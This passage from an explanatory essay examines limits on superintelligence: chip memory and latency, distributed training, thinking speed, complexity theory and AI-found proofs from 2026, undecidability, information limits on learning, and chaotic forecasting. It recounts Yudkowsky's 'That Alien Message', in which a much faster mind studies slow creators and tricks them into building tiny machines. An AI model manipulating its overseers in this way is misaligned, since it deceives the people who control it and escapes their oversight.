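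That delay is a bottleneck rather than a hard limit. Light could travel 177 kilometres in 0.59 milliseconds, so in a local network equipment and software account for nearly all the delay. Ma and Patterson suggest networks with fewer steps between chips, and memory stacked directly on processors. Each remedy has drawbacks. A kind of flash memory they discuss would hold ten times as much as today's fast memory, but it responds more slowly and wears out with repeated writing. Memory on the processor itself is fast but small. Ma and Patterson report that two companies, Cerebras and Groq, built chips around it and later had to add external memory as models outgrew them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (TechInsights, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has nonetheless returned to the idea with its Groq 3 chip.

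Investment is easing the shortage. In March 2026, Epoch AI put the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, growing about fourfold a year. According to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But more chips mostly mean more agents, and making each agent faster is harder. In an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, doubling a standard language model's writing speed takes about eight times the memory bandwidth per chip.

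### Training across a continent

Training also has steps that must run in sequence. The system processes a batch of text, adjusts the parameters, and only then starts the next batch. Within each batch, every layer needs the output of the layer before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could become. With the chips and methods of the time, efficiency would start to fall above about 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the largest run so far. At about 10^31 FLOP, delays would make it impossible to finish all the steps in three months, however many chips were added. Better links between chips might raise these figures up to a hundredfold. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers.

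Later work has been more optimistic. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, describes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch takes nearly five seconds to process, while light travels the length of the network in 24 milliseconds. Sending the updates takes about 220 milliseconds, including latency, and requires links with thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the run would take at most 5 per cent longer, and the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres.

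This design doesn't refute the 2024 estimate, because it assumes that engineers have solved the coordination problems inside each site. It also uses batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size projected from smaller experiments. DeepSeek v3, a leading model of late 2024, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. The projection is important because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph said larger batches were one of the changes that would move the limit.

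NVIDIA has trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. *Agora* (2026) describes a training run over the internet in which delay and chip type limited the speed, while bandwidth above a set minimum made no difference. According to its analysis, larger models need less bandwidth relative to their computation, because doubling a model's width and depth increases the work per token eightfold but only doubles the data passing from one group of layers to the next.

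Training can spread across a continent because the sites need to synchronize only once every five seconds. A model writing an answer across several sites would have to exchange data many times for each token. If the 32-layer model from the Mac example ran across Epoch AI's network and each exchange took 24 milliseconds, each token would take a second and a half.

### Minds thousands of times faster than ours

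In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". Such minds would never need to sleep, and could copy themselves and share their experiences.

They compare transistors, which can switch billions of times per second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times per second. If it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single nerve signal, a machine performing a billion operations per second would still get through a million signals in a row each second, 10,000 times as many as a neuron. They offer this to show what is possible in principle, not to predict what it takes to simulate a neuron.

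Physical limits would allow a machine to be much faster than the brain. The brain has around 10^11 neurons with up to about 10^4 connections each, so at a hundred signals per second it passes at most about 10^17 signals per second. Allowing a thousand operations for each signal gives 10^20 operations per second. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter is 10^40, so a machine a billion times slower than that would still perform a hundred billion times as many operations per second as the brain. The speed of light also leaves room for a large speed-up. A mind 10,000 times faster than ours could fill a data centre three kilometres across and still act as a whole, and one a million times faster could do so in a large hall.

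However, transistor speed is a poor guide to how fast today's systems think. A one-gigahertz chip goes through 34 million cycles if it takes 34 milliseconds to read its memory for one token. At that rate, about 30 tokens per second, it writes perhaps ten times as fast as a person talks, far short of 10,000 times. Better memory and links could close much of that gap, since no law of physics sets the present delays.

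Greater speed makes distance a bigger problem. To a mind a million times faster than ours, the 67 milliseconds a signal takes to reach the far side of the Earth would seem like nearly 19 hours, and a reply would take as long again. The mind might do better to keep a copy of itself there and let the two work separately, though each would then have to act without knowing what the other had just learned.

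## Problems that more computing power does not make easy

For some problems, the number of steps grows so quickly with the size of the problem that even an enormously faster machine can solve only slightly larger versions in the same time.

Suppose a laboratory runs two sessions a day, morning and afternoon, and a manager assigns each experiment to one of them. The laboratory has two of every machine, so three experiments that need the same kind of machine can't all run in one session. Ten experiments have 2^10, or 1,024, possible schedules, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Each further experiment doubles the number, so 100 experiments have about 10^30.

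A one-gigawatt site with the chips of 2026 performs roughly 10^22 operations per second. If it could test a whole schedule in one operation, a generous assumption, it would test 3 × 10^29 schedules in a year, enough to cover every possible schedule for about 98 experiments. A computer at Lloyd's limit for one kilogram of matter, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, would be nearly 29 orders of magnitude faster but could handle only about 95 more experiments, or 193 in total.

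Some methods are faster than trying every schedule. Each group of three that can't run together rules out two of the eight ways to place those experiments, so a program that checks the rules as it builds a schedule can skip many cases. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes such a method, which Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. It needs about 1.618^n steps for n experiments, multiplied by the length of the list of rules. The table leaves out that multiplier. Its last row shows a hypothetical method that needs only n^3 steps.

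| Method | Steps for n experiments | Largest n in a year at 10^22 steps per second | Largest n in a year at Lloyd's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every schedule | 2^n | 98 | 193 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618^n | 141 | 279 |
| Imaginary fast method | n^3 | 7 billion | 3 × 10^19 |

At today's speed, using the 1985 method instead of exhaustive search adds 43 experiments. Exhaustive search would have to run nine trillion times faster to add as many. Nobody knows whether a method like the one in the last row exists.

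### P, NP and NP-hardness

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The laboratory's problem is in NP because anyone can check a finished schedule against each rule. Formally, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a schedule that obeys every rule?"

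Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If the two classes are equal, whenever a computer can check an answer quickly, it can also find one quickly, at least by the theorists' definition of "quickly".

The best-known problem in NP is 3-SAT. It has n variables, each true or false, and a list of rules called clauses. Each clause lists three alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The laboratory's rules fit this form. For example, "A, B and C can't all run in the morning" means the same as "A runs in the afternoon, or B does, or C does".

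Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem. The translation works because checking a solution is a computation. Each bit in the computer's memory at each step becomes a variable, and rules require each step to follow correctly from the one before and the check to end in "yes". The variables can satisfy all the rules only if the original problem has a solution.

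A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. A problem with this property is NP-hard, and if it is also in NP, it is NP-complete. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says there are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, all equivalent. One of his examples is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. With three billion users, there are more than 10^2,200 groups to try, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

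Quantum computers probably wouldn't change this, because they can't try all the candidates at once and read off the one that works. The best general quantum search, which Lov Grover found in 1996, takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of candidates. At the same speed, a quantum computer could handle about twice as many variables, 196 instead of 98.

### Conjectured limits that fell

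Because nobody could prove that 3-SAT is hard, researchers relied on conjectures about how hard it is. One of the most important was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It says that for some constant c greater than zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double that minimum. If ETH is true, P and NP differ. Researchers had also used it to derive minimum running times for many other problems.

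The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published one the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Both companies also supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

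Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 raised to the power

C · n · log log n / √(log n),

where C is a constant. Dividing by √(log n) makes the exponent grow slightly more slowly than n, so for any c, however small, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

But "eventually" here means at enormous input sizes. Going from 65,536 variables to 10^77 only roughly halves the exponent per variable. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the original paper's settings to calculate that the faster of the algorithm's two versions simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The memory of Lloyd's laptop could hold only about 2^104 bits, so no computer will ever hold an input on which this algorithm is faster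 than exhaustive search.

In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the programs engineers already use for satisfiability, even if somebody finds one whose advantage appears sooner. The result also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities, because turning that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

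New methods narrowly beat two other conjectured limits in October. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. A known method takes about n^2 steps, and most researchers believed that no method could reduce the exponent. They believed the same about the n^3 steps a known method takes to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic's AI found methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

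Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method would save about 1 per cent of the steps on a list of a million numbers. Saving half the steps would require a list of 2^1,250 numbers. Gasarch suggests replacing the old conjecture with a weaker one, that no method can get below n^1.5 steps, at least until AI finds a method that does.

A conjectured limit can therefore fall without changing the practical one, but a big improvement may follow a tiny one. On 6 October OpenAI published a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For sixty years the best method had taken about n log n steps. The new one raised the log n factor to a power of roughly 0.9999999999999. Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that the right power is one half for circuits made of linear gates, according to Aaronson (2026) in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. With a million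 data points, that would cut the factor from 20 to about 4.5, again ignoring constants. Anyone forecasting what a superintelligence could compute should be wary of treating an unproved limit as a hard one.

### Limits that AI proved

The same half-power result also shows that no such circuit can do better. AI systems proved several limits of this kind in late 2026.

One of them concerns approximate answers. Suppose some pairs of experiments disturb each other, and the manager wants to divide the experiments between morning and afternoon so that as many of these pairs as possible are separated. Finding the best split is an NP-hard problem called Max Cut. A standard method always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best split would. For decades, nobody knew whether another fast method could guarantee more.

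The answer depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which hardly any can. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that, for a large group of optimisation problems, guaranteeing even slightly more than a standard method does is now known to be NP-hard. For Max Cut, guaranteeing more than 87.8 per cent of the best possible result is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so if P and NP differ, no intelligence will find a fast way to do it.

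On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that two more classes, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The classes resemble P and NP, but they concern formulas built from addition and multiplication instead of yes-or-no questions. The proofs are about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant, which many people learn at school, is ad − bc.

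For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. A 20-by-20 table has more than two billion billion such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The permanent has no such shortcut. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved a lower bound for any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n-by-n table. The circuit's size must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. This is faster than any power of n, but much slower than the roughly 2^n growth of the best known method.

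If a table has a 1 wherever an experiment could use a time slot and a 0 everywhere else, its permanent is the number of ways to give every experiment its own slot. A computer can quickly find one such assignment, and fast randomised methods can estimate how many there are, but polynomial-size circuits of this kind cannot compute the exact number.

The next day OpenAI proved a limit on how quickly matrices, which are tables of numbers, can be multiplied. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks. The method taught in school takes about n^3 steps for tables with n rows and columns. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in the late 1960s, and later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many experts expected it to reach 2, which would make multiplying two tables almost as quick as writing them down. In October, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4,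 which Amir Shpilka (2026) has since written up for human readers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November proof shows that no method can have a lower exponent. It is 111 pages long, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

So for large tables, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by at least 4.76, whatever the method. Today's AI chips are far above this minimum. They mostly use the method taught in school, for which doubling multiplies the work by eight, because the methods that are fastest in theory have overheads that make them slower at practical sizes. The minimum also applies only to tables with no special pattern. It would not apply to a neural network whose tables are mostly zeros, or limit one designed to need fewer multiplications.

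These proofs came much sooner than experts expected. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls that in January he thought the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years. Proofs like these are useful to any agent short of computing power because they show when to stop looking for a faster method.

### Where P versus NP stands

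P versus NP is still open. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that it had become the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved. He believes P and NP differ but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible fast method fails, including every possible neural network, and Fortnow says researchers have no good approach to this. One reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow is in effect betting that people would have failed for centuries.

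Aaronson agrees that P and NP probably differ, but he is more optimistic about how soon someone will prove it. His confidence that they differ fell from 97 to 95 per cent because of the failure of ETH, then rose to 96 because of the proof about VP and VNP. The day after writing that, he added on his blog that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far".

Rumours have added to the uncertainty. Aaronson also wrote that he was virtually certain that AI companies were holding back discoveries about cryptography, though he didn't know exactly what they were. Over the following weekend, people speculated that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption on the internet. The company then announced a far less useful algorithm. According to Quanta Magazine, it could break one little-used encryption method, but only on a quantum computer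 with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

On 2 December three US agencies said that AI had solved mathematical problems with implications for cryptography, according to *NSA and Tech Giants Urge Rapid Encryption Upgrades After Undisclosed AI Discoveries* (The Intellectualist, 2026). A Wall Street Journal excerpt in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Even a fast method for factoring wouldn't show that P equals NP, because factoring is not known to be NP-complete.

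Either answer to the question of whether P equals NP might change less in practice than expected. A method that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time, but for ten variables it could need 10^100 steps. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha says in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) that if P equalled NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". If P and NP differ, programs can still do well on the cases that people care about.

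### Worst cases and typical cases

Complexity theory usually describes the worst case, meaning the input of a given size that takes a method the longest. In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen argues that we can learn very little from such results about how powerful an AI could become. Branwen was replying to writers such as Ramez Naam, who had argued that extra intelligence would bring diminishing gains because most interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they grow.

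Branwen breaks that argument into steps and considers each one doubtful or false. According to the argument, the tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve them only at small sizes. The best agent could then solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can, which would earn it only slightly more, and the extra reward would make little difference in the long run.

The first step fails because worst cases are rare in practice. The essay quotes a report of a planning program that solved a satellite-scheduling problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million rules in 14.5 seconds. That is about 200,000 times as many variables as a gigawatt site could handle in a year by brute force. Many modern satisfiability programs use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces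 which guesses caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination, which can eliminate trillions of candidates at once. This works well on practical problems because they usually have a lot of structure, so the same few combinations repeatedly lead to contradictions.

Approximate answers are often good enough too. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. This is consistent with the results on approximation, which limit what a fast method can guarantee on every input, including inputs designed to defeat it. Real maps are much easier than those inputs. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor.

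A slight advantage can also grow over repeated contests. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with a leading program's 2016 rating of 3358. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Companies, investors and armies can build up small advantages in a similar way.

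Fortnow wrote in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that finding out a problem is NP-complete is now "a starting point to try other approaches" rather than a reason to give up. A year later he wrote that, apart from breaking codes, few real-world problems were left for which people would still need P to equal NP.

The objection defeats the claim that NP-hardness would keep AI weak. A system doesn't need perfect schedules to outperform every human planner, and *10 quick takes about AGI* is right that theorems about exact, fully general methods don't set a practical limit on what it could do. But complexity theory still helps predict which tasks will require a lot of computation. A reply to Branwen under *Complexity no bar to AI* on the forum LessWrong calls it "a decent heuristic", particularly when the theory is about typical cases and approximate answers.

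Some problems are also hard in typical cases. Random 3-SAT problems are hardest when they have about 4.3 rules per variable. With far fewer rules, almost any search finds a solution, and with far more, contradictions turn up quickly. Near 4.3, programs that solve industrial problems with millions of variables can get stuck on problems with several hundred. Cryptographers deliberately choose problems they believe are hard in nearly every case. Branwen points out that spies usually get around encryption by stealing keys or tampering with equipment. These methods can work, but they require people, access and time instead of computing power.

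Branwen's weakest reply is the suggestion that a powerful agent could overcome steep growth in the number of steps with thousands or millions of times more computing power. This works if the number of steps grows as n^2 or n^3. But if the agent can do no better than exhaustive search, a million times more computing power adds only about 20 variables to the largest problem it can solve.

Branwen accepts that the last fraction of a percentage point of accuracy can take "truly enormous amounts of computation to squeeze out". An agent with a fixed amount of computing power may have to choose between a perfect answer to one problem and very good answers to a thousand others. In the essay's conclusion, Branwen concedes that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

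### Questions that no program can answer

Even unlimited computing power would not be enough to answer some questions. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program existed. We could then use it to write another program, D, that reads a program's text and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, D runs forever, and if it wouldn't, D stops. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so the program we supposed can't exist.

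Questions like this are undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a particular word. OpenAI's October results showed that no program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known this about whole-number solutions since the 1970s.

No single method solves every case of an undecidable problem, though many individual cases are easy. A superintelligence could prove that a carefully designed program always stops, and it could run any program for a million steps to see whether it stops by then. But no set of true axioms that a program can list is enough to settle every case. If one were, a program could search the proofs one by one until it found a proof that a given program stops or that it never does, which would solve the problem Turing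 proved unsolvable.

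## What can be learned and predicted from limited data

Even with unlimited computing power, a mind could not work out how a coin had landed in a locked room unless it looked or got some other evidence of the result. Many questions about the world likewise depend on facts that have not reached the thinker, even when the answer is simple.

### How much information can arrive

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a way to measure how much one thing reveals about another. The information that a signal Y carries about a quantity X is

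I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left after seeing Y. A gauge that shows only whether a tank is more or less than half full gives at most one bit per reading, however hard anyone thinks about it.

The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. If a channel passes a range of frequencies B hertz wide, and random noise of power N disturbs a signal of power S, its capacity is

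C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second. A telephone line 3,000 hertz wide, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Clever coding can get as close to that figure as the sender likes with almost no errors, but no code can reliably exceed it. Doubling the strength of the signal adds only about a tenth.

Cameras, thermometers and network links are all channels between a mind and the world, and thinking about what they deliver cannot add to it. Let W be some fact about the world, D the data, and Z any conclusion that a mind computes from D. Then

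I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D).

Anyone who has D already has everything in Z, so they learn nothing more about W from Z. Someone who has only Z therefore can't know more about W than someone who has D.

Suppose a camera blurs a number plate so badly that a 3 and an 8 leave exactly the same smudge. A program can replace the smudge with a crisp 8, but only by guessing, perhaps because it has seen more plates with 8s. Thinking can't recover a distinction that the camera never recorded, though it can be very useful when the information is present but hard to extract, as in a photograph of a coded message.

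### What an ideal learner still needs

A learner with a billion equally likely explanations can rule out, on average, at most half of those remaining with each yes-or-no observation, so it needs about 30 observations to find the right one. A learner that rules out only a quarter each time needs about 72. Better reasoning can reduce the number of observations needed, but not below about 30.

The standard model of perfect learning is Solomonoff induction, which is also how the ideal agent AIXI learns. Genewein and colleagues note that no method makes fewer prediction mistakes on average across all environments a computer could generate. In this procedure, which no computer can run, the learner starts with every program that could produce its observations and, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, gives each a weight of 2^(−length). It discards programs whose output doesn't match what it has seen,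 then predicts the outcome with the most total weight among the remaining programs.

Suppose a program K bits long produces a string of 0s and 1s, and a learner tries to predict each bit. The learner starts by giving each possible program of length n a weight of 2^(−n), and these weights add up to no more than 1. It predicts the bit backed by the most weight, then discards every program that got the bit wrong. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never discarded, so the total can't fall below 2^(−K), and the learner can make at most K mistakes, even if the string goes on forever. If a 1,000-bit program describes the laws of some world, the learner will make at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting it.

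However, two programs that agree on everything so far keep the same relative weights, no matter how long the learner thinks. One program might print 0 forever, and another might print a million 0s and then switch to 1. After 999,999 zeros, both fit the data equally well. The learner will favour the shorter program, and if that is wrong, it can't find out from the data until it sees digit 1,000,001.

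### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would need very little data is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008), in which humanity plays the part of an AI that thinks much faster than its makers. Stars brighten and dim in a pattern aimed at Earth, sending one bit per second until about four million bits have arrived. Humanity, which in the story has an average IQ of 140, studies them for ten years before a second message comes. From these and later messages, people work out the physics of the senders' world, which has five dimensions. They also learn that the senders are slow and not very smart. Over half a billion years, which is only three days for the senders, people trick the senders' laboratories into building tiny machines.

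Yudkowsky accepts that what anyone can learn from given data is limited, but argues that the limit is far above anything people achieve. He says a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely hypothesis.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, by a computational physicist, examines this claim. A mind with no prior knowledge would learn a great deal from the first few video frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings in the middle shift more than those near the edge, and some disappear round the side, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple's speed is changing. After that, each frame adds less, and the twenty-first adds little new information.

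The frames don't show why the apple speeds up. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with the same force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object, the Earth, vastly heavier than anything in the picture. A video of two apples seems to count against his explanation, since they fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other. With nothing else acting on them, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The post's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A light breeze exerts billions of times more force on an apple than the other apple's gravity does. To measure such a weak attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

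Evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's is even harder to get. It came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse. For an apple falling near the ground, the two theories' predictions differ by something like one part in a billion, which is far too small to see in a webcam image a few hundred pixels high.

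Three uncompressed webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits, enough to write out both Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity many times over, but practically none of those bits depend on which theory is true. The physicist makes a similar point about a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which records little more than a toy camera would. The post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, and neither of the programs that drew them includes either theory.

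Several commenters replied that the apple is equally good evidence for Newton's and Einstein's theories, so the choice depends on which one the mind already considered more likely. Einstein's equation is short in the right notation, and it might seem more natural to a mind that had already worked out quantum physics. The physicist answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is far easier to compute. One commenter objected that a law can be simple to state but hard to calculate with.

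Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. A learner that has already narrowed the possibilities to two needs only one well-chosen observation to decide between them. But prior knowledge either comes from earlier data or rests on an assumption, such as that simple laws are more likely. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would think of general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three webcam frames of a falling apple. This is plausible, since mathematicians invented the geometry before physicists had a use for it, but the frames wouldn't give the superintelligence reason to rely on the theory.

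In the story itself, for example, two theories of the message remained after ten years of work by the best minds on Earth. The first 128 bits of the second message, which took about two minutes to arrive, were strong evidence against one of them.

Genewein and colleagues similarly ask whether a modern language model could reason its way to general relativity if it were trained on the usual amount of text, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. They think this is highly improbable, because the model would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. They raise the possibility that AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but not form new ones.

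This thought experiment withholds both ideas and observations from the model. A capable enough mind could reinvent calculus without new data, and the proofs AI produced in late 2026 make that easier to believe. But the drift in Mercury's orbit had to be observed, and astronomers didn't detect it until the nineteenth century. A brilliant model might think of general relativity, but its texts would contain no evidence favoring Einstein's theory over Newton's.

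### Chaos and forecast horizons

Knowing the laws exactly is not enough to predict the future either. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If errors double every t days, a forecast stays useful for

T = t · log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error).

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. If the initial measurements become a thousand times more precise, the error needs about ten doublings (2^10 ≈ 1,000), or 20 days, to grow back to its original size, so the forecast lasts about 20 days longer. Gaining another 20 days would require measurements a thousand times more precise again.

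Pinball has the same property. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round bumpers of radius R that are at least a distance L apart. If the ball arrives a small distance d off its expected path, the angle at which it hits the curved surface changes by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so by the next bumper the ball is off course by at least 2L/R times d. If R is 2 centimetres and L is 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to at least 2.4 centimetres, which is enough for the ball to miss a bumper.

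| Initial error reduced by a factor of | Extra days, if errors double every two days | Extra pinball bounces |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 40 | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 60 | 12.9 |

Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, because quantum uncertainty makes atomic precision the best possible. This limit is too strict, because quantum mechanics allows errors about ten million times smaller for something as heavy as a pinball. But the extra precision would add only about ten bounces.

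### Testing the two-week limit

In the examples so far, better measurements always extend the forecast, if only slowly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that they can extend weather forecasts only up to a limit, because small weather systems change faster than large ones. Errors in the smallest eddies grow quickly, spread to eddies twice as large, and so on up to whole storms. Suppose errors take five days to spread from eddies 500 kilometres wide to eddies twice that size, and each step below that takes 0.63 times as long as the one above, a ratio from the standard theory of turbulence. The steps then take 5 days, 3.1, 2.0, 1.2 and so on, and they add up to less than 14 days however many there are. Under these assumptions, even perfect measurements of ever smaller eddies would not extend the forecast beyond 14 days.

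Machine-learning weather models have given researchers a new way to test this limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. More detailed simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. They had it forecast past weather, compared the result with what happened, and worked backwards through the network to find small changes in the starting state that would have improved the forecast.

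Across 732 starting times in 2020, these changes cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and always by at least 77 per cent. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. The improvement was also much smaller in another model, Pangu-Weather, where the same starting states reduced the error by at most 21 per cent, on day four, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast on the same day.

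One possible reason is that the earlier changes to the starting weather were making up for faults in the model. In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting weather alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. Changing about 90,000 numbers in the model, a quarter of one per cent of the total, also cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. Changing only 1,536 numbers cut it by 71 per cent. A separate adjustment for each day of the forecast worked even better, but it made overfitting more likely, meaning that the adjustments might match only the weather they were chosen to reproduce. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer predictability limit for the real atmosphere.

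It is also unclear how much a model like GraphCast can reveal about Lorenz's argument. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that such models lack the fast growth of tiny errors because their training data leave out small, rapid changes. The models learn how those changes affect the large-scale weather on average, which improves their forecasts. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps shows no rapid growth of tiny errors, and its forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps shows something close to that growth, and its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. A model without the fast growth can't show that the atmosphere lacks it too. Small-scale errors might still affect large-scale weather only weakly, as Vonich and Hakim had suggested.

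Two weeks therefore looks like a good estimate of how far ahead detailed weather can be predicted, but it is not a proven hard limit. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) expresses the prediction horizon as the information in the initial measurements divided by the rate at which chaos destroys it. Slow, large-scale patterns lose information less quickly, so forecasters can predict them further ahead. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only these slow components. It performed about as well as the leading physics-based forecasting system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. It achieves this by leaving out finer details, such as whether it will rain on a particular day.

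### Steering what nobody can predict

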